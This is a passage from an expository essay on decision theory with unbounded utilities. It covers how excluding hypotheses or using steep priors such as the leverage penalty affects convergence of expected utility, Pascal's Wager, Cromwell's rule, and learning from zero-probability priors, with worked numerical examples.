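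These environments take little computation per perception, so no reasonable limit on computing time excludes them. But the longest running time among the first n halting programs grows faster than any computable function of n. If the agent gives environment n a probability of at least 2^-n, up to a constant factor, the expected utility diverges by de Blanc's argument, even though a program can easily list the whole class and the prior over it can be computable.

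### Recent work on universal agents

In their 2025 generalisation of AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter keep all the environments and restrict the utility function instead. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. Continuous utility functions are bounded in their setting, so they don't need, or prove, a convergence theorem for unbounded ones.

Wyeth and Hutter also study a second way to calculate expected utility. Because some programs in AIXI's prior stop making predictions, the probabilities of the possible continuations can add up to less than the probability of the history so far. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and they calculate expected utility with the *Choquet integral*. For a bounded utility function, this integral equals the lowest expected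 utility that can result from distributing the missing probability over the continuations.

Taking a pessimistic view of the missing probability doesn't prevent very large utilities from causing divergence. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral is finite for bounded functions and may be infinite for other non-negative ones. It is infinite for the agent that counts reds, because the pessimism affects only programs that stop predicting, and the environments that cause the divergence never stop.

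The technical results come from an early conference paper without complete proofs, according to *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short summary by one of the two authors.

### Convergence without any exclusion

An agent can also get convergent sums while keeping every hypothesis, as we saw for the case where utility equals the printed number. The general method starts from a list f_1, f_2, f_3, ... of all the computable hypotheses consistent with the data, and sets

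p(f_n) = c × 2^-n / (1 + the largest |U(f_n(k))| for k from 1 to n),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

For any button k and any hypothesis f_n with n ≥ k, the denominator is larger than the size of f_n's utility at button k, so f_n contributes less than c × 2^-n to that button's expected utility. The first k − 1 hypotheses each contribute a finite amount. The expected utility of every button therefore converges absolutely, although no hypothesis has probability zero. For example, if the rule that prints 9^9^9^9 is 50th in the list, it contributes less than c × 2^-50 to the expected utility of button 2.

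De Blanc's theorem implies that this steep prior can't have a computable lower bound if the utility function meets his condition. A commenter on the 2011 example tentatively suggested a similar prior, with probabilities of 2^-n/U(n), but calculating U(n) never ends for some programs. The steep prior avoids this only because its definition starts from a list of the programs that halt on every input, and no program can produce that list.

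One might think that the prior has to be fitted to a particular utility function, but a single prior can serve all the computable ones at once. There are only as many computable utility functions as there are programs, so we can list them too, as V_1, V_2, V_3 and so on. Let W_n be the largest value of |V_j(f_n(k))| for j and k from 1 to n, and set

p(f_n) = c × 2^-n / (1 + W_n).

For the utility function V_j and button k, the nth hypothesis contributes less than c × 2^-n to the expected utility whenever n is at least as large as both j and k. So every button's expected utility converges under every computable utility function. An agent could adopt this prior before it had any preferences, provided that its later preferences were computable. A prior can therefore be steep enough for convergence without depending on what the agent values, which matters for whether such a prior can be rational.

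No prior of this kind makes expected utility converge for every utility function. If the agent excludes no computable hypothesis that fits the data, an untested button k has some positive probability P_m of printing each whole number m. If the utility of m is 1/P_m, each number contributes exactly 1 to the expected utility of button k, and the sum diverges. Under the prior just described, this utility function must be uncomputable, because expected utility converges for all the computable ones.

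### Dividing by the number of people affected

The best-known prior of this steep but positive kind comes from discussions of Pascal's mugging. LessWrong's entry on the subject attributes it to the economist Robin Hanson, who suggested reducing the prior probability of any hypothesis on which the agent is in an unusual position to affect a large number of people who can't affect the agent in the same way. Among N people, only about one can decide the fate of all the others, so a person who doesn't yet know which of them they are should assign a probability of about 1/N to being that one.

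*Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls this the *leverage penalty* and refines the counting. Suppose that at most 10 people can count as solely responsible for any one event, and that at most 10 such events can settle a given person's fate. Then a randomly chosen agent has at most a 100/N chance of being solely responsible for the fate of N people. The factor of 100 does not affect convergence.

If utility is proportional to the number of people affected, the leverage penalty gives a utility-penalising prior. Dividing probabilities by that number does not always make expected utility converge. *Pascal's Muggle* describes a case with a probability of 1/N of saving N lives, 1/(N + 1) of saving N + 1 lives, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected life, and there are infinitely many possibilities.

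The numbers 1/N, 1/(N + 1), … can't be the probabilities of competing hypotheses, because their sum is infinite. If we use a slightly steeper prior, where the probability of affecting N people is proportional to 1/N², the probabilities have a finite sum. But the expected number of people affected is still infinite, because it is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ….

To see when the penalty works, write the prior as

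p(h) = c × w(h)/N(h),

where N(h) is the number of people affected if h is true and w(h) is the weight the hypothesis would have without the penalty. If the size of the utility is at most b × N(h) for some constant b, the factors of N(h) cancel, and

Σ p(h) × |U(h)| ≤ b × c × Σ w(h).

Dividing the original weights by the number of people therefore makes expected utility converge whenever those weights have a finite sum and utility grows no faster than the number of people. If utility is proportional to the number of people, the finite sum is also necessary. In the 1/N² example, the original weights were 1/N, which have an infinite sum.

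Weights based on the length of the shortest program do have a finite sum, so a leverage penalty combined with the usual complexity penalty converges, as expected in *Pascal's Muggle*. The combined prior still gives a positive probability to every hypothesis with a finite number of people. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to this prior or to the steep prior, because no program can read the text of another and always compute an upper limit on how many people the other will simulate.

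Both conditions can fail. If utility grows with the square of the number of people, N, then dividing by N still leaves a factor of N in each term, and weights based on program length don't shrink fast enough to offset it.

Utility may also not depend on the number of people at all. Readers of *Pascal's Muggle* raised the case of a threat to make one person suffer for 3↑↑↑3 years. Only one person is affected, so a penalty for affecting many people doesn't reduce the threat's probability. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* raises a related doubt about beings whose welfare matters but who are not agents. If a world contains a single agent and N such beings, the agent can't be surprised to find itself in control, since there is no other agent it might have been.

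*Pascal's Muggle* offers a possible answer to both cases: count points in a network of causes and effects instead of agents. A life of 3↑↑↑3 years contains at least that many points, and so do N passive beings. A randomly chosen point would then rarely control most of the others. This preserves the mathematics, but the original argument depended on agents who wonder which agent they are, and it is less clear why anyone should reason as if they were a randomly chosen cause.

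A penalty on running time would cover the same cases more directly. A program that simulates N lives, or one life of N years, has to run for at least N steps, so dividing its weight by its running time reduces that weight by a factor of at least N. But this penalty also brings back the doubt about the painted galaxies.

None of these penalties makes an agent ignore long shots. If utility is proportional to the number of people, then under the leverage penalty a hypothesis about ten people and one about 3↑↑↑3 people contribute equally to expected utility when their weights before the penalty are equal. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues more generally that priors that penalise large utilities can still favour some gambles with a very small chance of success.

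### What exclusion adds

A prior can be positive everywhere and still give convergent sums for some utility functions. One reason to exclude hypotheses anyway is to get convergence for every utility function, as the time-limited class did. No prior can do that for an untested button without exclusions. The sums converge for every utility function exactly when only finitely many numbers have a positive probability of being printed. The utilities of finitely many numbers are bounded, so the sum converges. If there are infinitely many such numbers, the sum diverges for the utility function that assigns 1/P_m to each such number m, where P_m is the probability that the button prints m.

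Another reason to restrict the class is that an agent can then calculate with it. In the 2011 example, a program can list the hypotheses, compute the exact probability of each, and work out what any button would print. It can also bound the error of a partial sum, because the hypotheses after the first 20 contribute at most 3/2^20, or about 0.000003, to any expected utility. If the partial sums for two buttons differ by more than twice that amount, the program can stop and report which button is better.

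The steep prior doesn't allow anything like this, because its definition requires a complete list of the computable hypotheses that fit the data, and no program can produce one. A commenter gave a short proof in the 2011 exchange. Suppose a program lists f_1, f_2, f_3 and so on, all total and consistent with the data. Then define a new rule that prints the observed numbers on the tested buttons, and on the n-th untested button prints 1 more than f_n would. This rule is computable and fits the data, but it differs from every hypothesis in the list.

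We can write down this missing rule for the 2011 example, with the outputs rounded down and button 1 already tested. Under f_1, button 2 would print 1, so the new rule prints 2. Under f_2, button 3 would print 3, so the new rule prints 4. It then prints 7 on button 4 and 15 on button 5, and it differs from every f_i.

An agent that works from a computable list of complete hypotheses has to exclude some that fit the data, even if convergence is not the goal. Solomonoff avoided this by also including programs that may stop predicting, since an algorithm can list this larger set. But the weights still have a computable lower bound, so the divergence remains.

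Restricting the class of hypotheses makes it possible to have both a computable prior and expected utilities that converge. An agent with a computable unbounded utility function can't have both if it keeps every computable hypothesis consistent with its data. But a computable list of hypotheses doesn't guarantee convergence, as shown by the environments that show red until a program halts. The probabilities also have to fall fast enough compared with the utilities.

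### Whether convergence survives new evidence

An agent whose prior gives absolutely convergent expected utilities doesn't have to check convergence again after each observation. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* shows that updating on evidence E multiplies the sum of the absolute values of the probability-weighted utilities by at most 1/P(E), so evidence with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can make that sum at most 1,000 times larger.

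The convergence has to be absolute for this to work. In the Pasadena game, the terms add up to about 0.69 in their usual order. Suppose the player learns that the first head came on an odd toss, which had a probability of 2/3. The negative terms disappear, and the expected utility becomes 3/2 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …), which is infinite. If the series converged absolutely, the positive terms alone would have a finite sum, so the expected utility would stay finite without the negative ones.

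The factor 1/P(E) can grow without limit as evidence accumulates, so the bound does not establish convergence after infinitely many observations. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* conjectures that the sum still converges almost surely in that case, and leaves the proof as an open problem. The conjecture is true because the agent's sum before it sees the evidence equals the average of the sums it would have after each possible set of observations, weighted by the probability of making them. The sum before the evidence is finite, and a positive probability of ending up with an infinite sum would make the average infinite.

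The same reasoning shows that large increases along the way are unlikely. Ville's inequality implies that, under the agent's own prior, the sum has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 times its starting value.

All of these guarantees require the evidence to have positive probability under the hypotheses the agent has not excluded. In the 2011 example, button 1 prints 1 under every f_i. If the machine had printed 2, P(E) would have been zero, and the agent could not have updated by Bayes' rule, which divides by P(E).

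## How an exclusion changes which option comes out best

An exclusion that makes expected utilities converge also changes their values, and it can change which option has the highest expected utility. The effect depends on how probable the excluded hypotheses were and on how the options compare if one of those hypotheses is true.

### The size of the change

Suppose an agent excludes hypotheses with a total probability of e and scales up the rest. For an option a, let K(a) be its average utility over the kept hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, and let L(a) be the same average over the hypotheses left out. Before the exclusion,

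EU(a) = (1 − e) × K(a) + e × L(a).

After the exclusion, the expected utility is just K(a). The change is therefore

K(a) − EU(a) = e × (K(a) − L(a)).

We can check this on the machine that printed 2 when the agent pressed button 1. The agent gave probability 0.5 to Constant and 0.25 each to Double and Countdown, so button 3 had an expected utility of 2.5 and button 2 had 2.25. If the agent excludes Double, the probability of Constant rises to 2/3 and that of Countdown to 1/3. Button 2 is then worth 5/3 and button 3 only 4/3, so the ranking reverses. Button 3 loses more because it would print 6 under Double. Its expected utility changes by 0.25 × (4/3 − 6) = −7/6, from 2.5 to 4/3.

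Excluding hypotheses with total probability e reverses the ranking of two options when one option leads on average over the kept hypotheses, but the other's average lead over the excluded ones is more than (1 − e)/e times as large. Here e = 0.25, so the second lead must be more than three times the first. Button 2 leads by 1/3 over the kept hypotheses and button 3 leads by 2 under Double, which is six times as much, so the exclusion moves button 2 ahead of button 3. If e were one in a million, the lead over the excluded hypotheses would have to be more than 999,999 times as large.

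With a bounded utility function, such enormous ratios occur only when the options are nearly tied. If every utility lies between −M and M, then K(a) and L(a) differ by at most 2M, so an exclusion changes each option's expected utility by at most 2Me. It can't reverse a lead larger than 2Me, because the excluded hypotheses contribute at most 2Me to that lead. If M is 100 and e is 1 in 10,000, only leads of 0.02 or less can be reversed.

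With an unbounded utility function, there is no such limit. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion adds 1,000 to an option's expected utility if the option would have a utility of a trillion under that hypothesis. For any positive e, excluding the hypothesis can reverse any given lead if the utility is large enough.

### Zero and almost zero

The identity assumes that both averages exist. If the average over the excluded hypotheses is infinite, giving them any positive probability, however small, can decide the comparison.

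In the 2011 example, hypothesis f_i has probability 3/4^i, and button 3 beats button 2 by 2.33 to 1.8. We can add a second family of hypotheses, g_1, g_2, g_3, …. Under g_i, button 2 prints 8^i and every other button prints 1. Button 1 prints 1 under every hypothesis in both families, so pressing it doesn't help distinguish them. If the second family has total probability d, then g_i has probability d × 3/4^i and f_i now has probability (1 − d) × 3/4^i.

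The expected utility of button 3 becomes 7/3 − 4d/3, which is almost unchanged if d is small. But for button 2, hypothesis g_i contributes

d × 3/4^i × 8^i = 3d × 2^i.

These contributions double at each step, so button 2 has infinite expected utility and beats button 3 whether d is 1/10 or 10^-100. Button 3 wins only when d is exactly 0.

Small errors in a probability usually have small effects on a decision. Here, though, the agent makes the same choice whatever probability it gives the second family, unless that probability is exactly zero. The expected utility of button 2 is infinite for any d above 0, however small, and 1.8 at d = 0.

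Excluding part of the family gives finite values, but the choice is still fragile. Suppose d is one in a million and the agent keeps only g_1 to g_N. Together, these hypotheses add about 6d × (2^N − 1) to the value of button 2. Button 2 is worth about 2.19 and loses when N = 16, but it is worth about 2.59 and wins when N = 17. The agent's choice therefore depends on whether it keeps g_17, a hypothesis whose probability is less than 2 in 10^16.

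### Where to put the cutoff

Button 2 stays ahead once the agent keeps enough of the family, but in some other cases neither option does. Suppose hypothesis n has probability 2^-n and, if it is true, option A's utility exceeds option B's by (−4)^n, so B is better when n is odd. Hypothesis n then contributes 2^-n × (−4)^n = (−2)^n to A's lead in expected utility.

The agent might exclude every hypothesis after some point in the list. The table shows A's lead over B for several cutoffs, and for a second case in which A is better than B by (−1)^n. The figures leave out the rescaling, which would multiply each one by a positive number no greater than 2 and so can't change which option is better.

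| Last hypothesis kept | A's lead if the difference is (−4)^n | A's lead if the difference is (−1)^n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −6 | −0.375 |
| 4 | 10 | −0.3125 |
| 20 | 699,050 | about −0.3333 |
| 21 | −1,398,102 | about −0.3333 |

In the first case, A has the higher expected utility at every even cutoff and B at every odd one, and the margin grows as the cutoff rises. An agent that stops at 20 excludes hypotheses with a total probability of about one in a million, and one that stops at 21 excludes about half as much. Both might say they ignore only the most far-fetched possibilities, but the first chooses A and the second chooses B.

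It would be hard to justify one cutoff over the other. If the hypotheses are listed from simple to complex, measuring complexity with a different programming language could move a hypothesis by one place, which would be enough to change which option comes out best. An agent that already wanted to choose A could also pick an even cutoff and justify it as caution.

In the second case B wins at every cutoff, and its lead converges to 1/3. But if the agent excludes only hypothesis 1, which has probability 1/2, A wins, because the remaining terms add up to 1/6 in its favour. Since the options' utilities never differ by more than 1, an exclusion can change the winner only if the excluded hypotheses have a total probability of more than 1/3.

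More generally, suppose two options have a finite sum, over all hypotheses, of P(h) times the absolute difference in their utilities under h. Then the part of the sum after the nth hypothesis shrinks towards zero as n grows. Unless the options have equal expected utility, this remainder eventually becomes smaller than the better option's advantage, and the same option comes out best at every later cutoff. An agent can then exclude the remaining hypotheses without defending the exact cutoff.

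### Comparing options by expected differences

The stable case doesn't require either option to have a finite expected utility. Suppose that under hypothesis n, B is worth 4^n and A is worth 4^n + (−1)^n. Both expected utilities are then infinite, but B is still ahead by 1/3 if we subtract A's utility from B's under each hypothesis before summing.

Hájek and Nover, and separately Mark Colyvan, proposed comparing options in this way. In *No expectations* (2006), Colyvan had argued that dominance reasoning can give the right answer where expected utility fails. An option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. He then developed a rule based on differences in *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008). Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, states a slightly extended version of the rule. The relative expected utility of a over b is

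REU(a, b) = Σ P(h) × (U(a, h) − U(b, h)),

provided that the sum has the same value, finite or infinite, in every order. The agent may choose a if this value is at least 0 against every alternative. The relative expected utility of the Petrograd game over the St. Petersburg game is 1, so the agent should prefer Petrograd.

If two options have equal utility under a hypothesis, that hypothesis contributes nothing to the difference in their expected utilities, so excluding it only rescales the other terms and doesn't change which option is better. An agent choosing between two untested buttons can therefore keep the hypotheses from de Blanc's 2007 proof, because their enormous utilities are the same for both buttons and cancel. The difference still diverges under the modified versions, in which only one of the buttons prints the enormous number.

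One of Meacham's three worries about the rule is that it requires the probabilities of the states of the world to be independent of the agent's choice. This requirement causes no problem for the machine, because each hypothesis already describes how outcomes depend on choices, and pressing a button doesn't affect which hypothesis is true.

More seriously, the rule compares utilities state by state, which can fail when the options depend on different random events. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game for every sequence of tosses. If the same coin decides both games, the relative expected utility of Altadena is 1. If each game has its own coin, a huge win in one can coincide with a huge loss in the other, and the sum of the differences no longer converges. Meacham's solution is to rank each option's outcomes from worst to best and compare outcomes at the same rank. This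 makes Altadena better by 1 whether or not the games share a coin.

The differences may themselves fail to converge, as they do when A is better than B by (−4)^n. Meacham draws on a proposal by Easwaran for some cases of this kind. In its basic form, one calculates an option's expected utility using only the outcomes with utilities no larger than some limit, then raises the limit and sees whether the results approach a fixed value. This resembles an exclusion with a moving cutoff, except that every outcome eventually counts. But this method doesn't help here, because if B is always worth 0, the results for A are −2, 2, −6, 10 and so on, as before. Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, likewise concluded that relative expectation theory solves some of these problems but not all.

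Even when the same option wins at every cutoff, the choice of cutoff can determine how much the agent should pay for it. *New Pascal's Mugging idea for potential solution*, an online discussion, gives an example in which hypothesis n has probability 2^-n. Option A is worth 2 under the first hypothesis, and its value grows tenfold with each later one. Option B is worth 1 under the first, and its value grows fivefold. Both options have infinite expected utility, but A is worth more under every hypothesis, and the author concludes that A is clearly better.

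A commenter asked how much the agent should give up to get A instead of B. The expected difference is infinite, so it should give up any finite amount. If it gives up 1,000, A is worse than B under the first three hypotheses, which have a total probability of 7/8, yet the rule still ranks A higher. The author agreed that this seemed wrong. The most the agent should give up is about 30 if it excludes every hypothesis after the third, and about 2.4 million if it excludes every hypothesis after the tenth.

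The same commenter objected that shifting the terms can reverse the comparison. Suppose the hypotheses contribute 1, 2, 3, 4, … to the expected utility of one option and 2, 3, 4, 5, … to that of another. The second option is ahead in every position. But putting two zeros at the front of the second list makes it 0, 0, 2, 3, …, which puts the first option ahead in every position, although neither total has changed. The objection succeeds against anyone who compares the two series only as lists of numbers. Relative expectation theory avoids it by subtracting utilities that belong to the same hypothesis, so both terms always describe the same possible world.

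### Options that differ only on excluded hypotheses

If two options differ only on excluded hypotheses, every term in their expected utility difference is zero, so the options tie, even if one is never worse than the other and is sometimes much better.

Suppose the agent has excluded Double, and a stranger offers it a contract under which it must pay 1,000 units if button 2 prints 4, and nothing otherwise. Button 2 prints 2 under Constant and 1 under Countdown, so the agent calculates an expected loss of zero and is indifferent between signing and refusing. Yet signing can't benefit the agent, and it costs 1,000 units if Double is true. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) calls this kind of argument an "almost-Dutch Book" argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money in every possible case, whereas this contract loses money only in some. If the stranger offers a penny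 for signing, the agent strictly prefers to sign, and would do so even if the penalty were a trillion units.

The same tie occurs with continuous quantities. Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, imagines a dart that lands at a random point between 0 and 1. One option pays a million dollars if the dart hits exactly 1/2, and the other pays nothing. Both have an expected utility of 0, but Hájek thinks that the first is better and that the example refutes expected utility theory as usually interpreted. Vallentyne, in *Standard decision theory corrected*, gives a similar case with a thousand winning states, each of probability zero, and also concludes that the chance of a prize is better than no chance.

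Real-number probabilities force the zero in the dart example but not the zero for Double, so the tie is harder to excuse in Double's case. A defender of exclusion could reply that the tie is correct if the agent is certain that Double is false, just as nobody should care about a penalty for the machine printing a number that is both even and odd. The defender would need some other reason for certainty about Double, because Double involves no contradiction and fits the data.

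An agent can reduce this problem by using dominance as a tie-breaker. It would first compare expected utilities, and choose the dominant option only if they are equal. It would refuse the stranger's contract when offered nothing for signing. It would still sign for a penny, because signing then makes it better off under every hypothesis it has kept, and neither option dominates.

*Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2026) departs more systematically from expected utility. It includes "implausible events", which the agent considers unlikely but still possible. These events have zero prior probability but can sometimes influence choices made in advance. The aim is to describe an agent that has well-defined beliefs even after something unexpected happens. Ordinary expected utility can't do this because it ignores events with zero prior probability.

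#### Protection and information

An agent that compares options only by expected utility places no value on protection against a hypothesis it has excluded. Suppose that under one hypothesis, pressing any untested button causes a loss of a million units, and that a safety device would prevent this loss. If the agent gives the hypothesis a probability of one in a million, it should pay up to 1 unit for the device before pressing an untested button. If it excludes the hypothesis, it should pay nothing, even if the possible loss is a trillion units.

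Information about an excluded hypothesis is also worthless. Before the agent excluded Double, it would have benefited from learning whether Double was true. If it learned that Double was true, it could press button 3 and get 6. If it learned that Double was false, it could press button 2, which would then be worth 5/3. Its expected utility with this information was

0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 5/3 = 2.75,

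compared with 2.5 for pressing button 3 without it. The information was therefore worth 0.25 units. After excluding Double, the agent is certain that the answer will be no. It expects to press button 2 whether or not it asks, so it should pay nothing for the answer.

Two propositions are independent, on the usual definition, if the probability that both are true equals the product of their separate probabilities. Hájek points out that any proposition with probability zero is therefore independent of itself, since 0 = 0 × 0. By this definition, learning that Double is true would be irrelevant to whether it is true.

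The same indifference affects plans. An agent might plan to press button 2 and, if it prints 4, to throw away everything it owns. If the agent has excluded Double, and none of its remaining hypotheses makes button 2 print 4, this plan has the same expected utility as one without the last step. In his work on rational planning with decision trees, the economist Hammond starts by requiring that an agent avoid consequences it could have predicted it would regret. Together with some further assumptions, including a form of continuity, this requirement leads to a version of expected utility that rules out zero probabilities.

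#### The cost of not excluding

An agent that keeps every hypothesis can also end up with a dominated result. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Lin, who values money linearly and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game with prizes in dollars. Someone offers her $100 plus a ticket to a separate game with the same rules in exchange for her ticket. Lin pays $50 to travel to the swap. Just before it takes place, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite amount, so she refuses the swap and goes home with the same ticket and $50 less.

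Lin would have refused no matter what the other ticket had won, because every possible prize is finite. She has therefore followed a plan that leaves her $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home, however the games turn out. Russell and Isaacs show that, in a variant of the story, an agent who foresees this problem will pay to avoid learning the result.

Lin would have avoided this if she had excluded every game longer than 20 tosses. Her own ticket would then have been worth about $20, and she would have accepted any prize plus $100. But she would also have considered her ticket no better than one that becomes void after 20 tosses, although hers never pays less and could win millions. Dominance therefore counts against both approaches. Without an exclusion, Lin can follow a series of individually attractive choices to a certain loss, whereas with one she may give up a possible gain, but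 only in cases she thinks have no chance of happening.

### Pascal's Wager

Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should bet on the existence of God, is the best-known case in which a probability of zero changes a decision. Hacking called it the first well-understood contribution to decision theory. Hájek and Jackson present it as a choice between wagering for God, by believing or by making a religious commitment, and not wagering for God. Let p be the probability that God exists, and f1, f2 and f3 be finite utilities.

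| Option | God exists | God does not exist | Expected utility if p > 0 | Expected utility if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 | ∞ | f1 |
| Don't wager | f2 | f3 | finite | f3 |

If p, the probability that God exists, is positive, wagering for God has the higher expected utility however small p is. If p is zero, the usual convention that 0 × ∞ = 0, which is needed only because the reward is infinite, removes that reward from the calculation. The comparison is then between f1 and f3, the payoffs of wagering and not wagering if God does not exist. Someone who gives God's existence zero probability and thinks a religious life would leave them worse off should therefore not wager.

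The preference changes abruptly at p = 0, just as button 2 loses its lead only when d reaches 0. Hájek and Jackson illustrate this with an imaginary dial that controls the probability of getting salvation rather than nothing. The gamble is better than a certain dollar at every positive setting and worse only at zero.

The Wager also works with a finite reward, if the reward is large enough. Hájek and Jackson note that Pascal's potential audience is finite, so among those who give God's existence a positive probability, someone gives the smallest one. A reward large enough to persuade that person will persuade all the others too. Suppose that this smallest probability is one in a million, and that wagering lowers utility by 1 unit if God does not exist. By the condition for reversing a ranking, the advantage of wagering if God exists must then be more than 999,999 units. The only people no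 finite reward could persuade are those who give God's existence a probability of exactly zero.

Pascal also gave a dominance argument, which doesn't depend on the probability that God exists. If f1 is at least as large as f3, wagering is never worse than not wagering, and it is far better if God exists. Hájek and Jackson think this should persuade someone who gives God probability zero but still considers God's existence possible, although they note that the argument faces other objections. For such a person, the two options have equal expected utility if f1 equals f3, and dominance then favours wagering. But if wagering means giving up even one hour of worldly pleasure when God does not exist, f1 is smaller than f3 and wagering no longer dominates. Someone who gives God probability zero should then refuse to wager, whatever the reward.

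## What an agent can never learn about a hypothesis it has excluded

Evidence won't move someone who gives God's existence probability zero either, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

### Why zero stays zero

Let H be an excluded hypothesis, so that P(H) = 0, and let E be any evidence with P(E) > 0. H and E together can't be more probable than H alone, so P(H and E) is also 0, and

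P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0.

The next update starts from this new zero, so the result holds after any number of observations, however well H predicted them.

Enough evidence can make a hypothesis probable even if its initial probability was tiny, as long as it was not zero. Suppose the odds against a hypothesis are a trillion to 1, and each of several independent observations is 1,000 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. After five observations the odds are 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that a probability of 0 or 1 corresponds to infinite log odds. Each observation adds or subtracts a finite amount, which leaves infinite log odds unchanged.

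Some positive probabilities are nearly as hard to move. Since P(H and E) is at most P(H), we have

P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E),

so evidence can raise H to 1/2 only if the agent gave that evidence a probability of at most 2 × P(H). Pruss (2021), in *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity*, argues that a theory like relativity should be confirmable before the heat death of the universe, and perhaps within a human lifetime. People can distinguish only finitely many perceptual states, and each piece of evidence takes time to gather. A low enough prior therefore leaves no hope of confirming the theory in time, and Pruss thinks 10^-100 is probably too low. He doesn't ask this of every hypothesis, and gives the example of 10^10000 fair coin tosses that all land heads. But anyone who objects to exclusion because it makes a hypothesis unconfirmable has to object to some positive priors as well.

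### Evidence the agent thought impossible

The proof requires P(E) > 0. Suppose the agent with the machine has excluded Double and kept only Constant and Countdown, and button 2 then prints 4. Neither remaining hypothesis allows this, so P(E) = 0 and the agent can't update by Bayes' rule. It now knows that its list of hypotheses was wrong, but it has no new probability for Double or for anything else. The agent can start again with a prior that includes Double, but its old probabilities don't determine what that prior should be.

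The agent could instead decide in advance what to believe if an event it gave probability zero happens, by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from unconditional ones. It might set P(Double | button 2 prints 4) at 0.9, but nothing in its other probabilities supports 0.9 over 0.1. With continuous quantities, the answer can also depend on how the agent describes the evidence. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, illustrates this with Borel's paradox. A point lies at random in a unit square, with coordinates X and Y, and we learn that it is on the diagonal through the origin, which has probability zero. If we treat this as the limit of Y/X being close to 1, the possible points form a wedge that widens away from the origin, and X exceeds 1/2 with probability 3/4. If we treat it as the limit of X − Y being close to 0, they form a strip of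 constant width, and the probability is 1/2.

### Cromwell's rule

Lindley thought it unreasonably rigid to keep a probability at zero whatever the evidence, but the usual axioms of probability permit it. He therefore proposed adding the requirement that if a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them may have probability zero. He suggested calling this *Cromwell's rule*, because Oliver Cromwell had advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong.

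For a continuous quantity, Lindley's equivalent is that the probability density should not be zero anywhere, or alternatively that no open set should have probability zero. Every interval of possible values, however short, must then have positive probability, but a single value may have probability zero. The rule does not apply to logic and mathematics. Once a calculation establishes the millionth digit of π, the other nine digits rightly get probability zero.

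Lindley's *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000) gives a stricter version, close to regularity, in which A has probability 1 given B only if A follows logically from B. An agent that spreads its probability evenly over a coin's possible biases gives probability 1 to the claim that the bias is not exactly 0.5, although logic does not require this. So the even spread satisfies the 1980 rule but violates the 2000 one.

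In his best-known defence of Cromwell's rule, quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, Lindley recommends assigning a probability of perhaps one in a million to the moon being made of green cheese. If you assigned zero, even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind.

### A coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.9. An agent gives probability 1/2 to a chance of 0.3 and 1/2 to a chance of 0.6, and excludes every other value. It tosses the coin 20 times and gets 18 heads. Each head is twice as probable under 0.6 as under 0.3, and each tail is 4/7 as probable, so the odds in favour of 0.6 are now

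2^18 × (4/7)^2, or about 85,600 to 1.

After 100 tosses with 90 heads, the odds of 0.6 over 0.3 are about 4.6 × 10^24 to 1. The agent becomes ever more certain of a false hypothesis, and it still expects heads on only 60% of future tosses. It gets no warning of its mistake. The machine printed a number that none of the agent's hypotheses allowed, but every sequence of heads and tails has positive probability under both 0.3 and 0.6, so Bayes' rule always gives a posterior.

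Another agent begins with a uniform prior over all chances from 0 to 1. After h heads in n tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 19/22, or about 0.86. Its probability that the chance is above 0.8 has risen from 0.2 to about 0.82. Yet its probability that the chance is exactly 0.9, the true value, was zero at the start and is still zero.

The agent with the uniform prior gives zero probability to the exact value 0.9 but positive probability to every interval around it, and the evidence shifts probability into the short ones. The other agent gives zero probability to everything above 0.6, so updating on the evidence leaves the probability of values near 0.9 at zero. An agent can still learn roughly what the true value is after excluding that exact value, but not after excluding a whole neighbourhood of it.

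What counts as a neighbourhood depends on how many possibilities the agent considers. Lindley describes an agent that is certain a coin is fair and its tosses are independent. After 100 zeros in a row, it still gives the next digit an even chance of being 1. Spreading probability over all possible chances of a 1 fixes this, but if the digits then alternate between 0 and 1, the agent's prediction stays near 1/2 when it should be close to certain. Letting each digit depend on the one before fixes that, but the agent still can't learn the repeating pattern 011, because a 1 is followed by a 0 as often as by another 1. Each model gives zero density to possibilities that the next one allows. Lindley advises working with a simple model but being prepared to abandon it when the data are surprising.

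Giving positive probability to rules near the truth is not always enough, either. Suppose Constant is true but excluded, and the agent keeps the rules S_1, S_2, S_3 and so on, where S_n prints 2 on the first n buttons and 9 on all later ones. For any n, S_n and every later rule agree with Constant on the first n buttons. The agent presses the buttons in order and always sees 2.

- If S_n has probability 2^-n, the agent gives the next button a probability of 1/2 of printing 9, no matter how many 2s it has seen. It never learns.
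- If S_n has probability 1/(n(n + 1)), the probability that the next button prints 9 is 1/(n + 1) after n presses. Its predictions approach those of Constant, although Constant still has probability zero.

### When do disagreements disappear?

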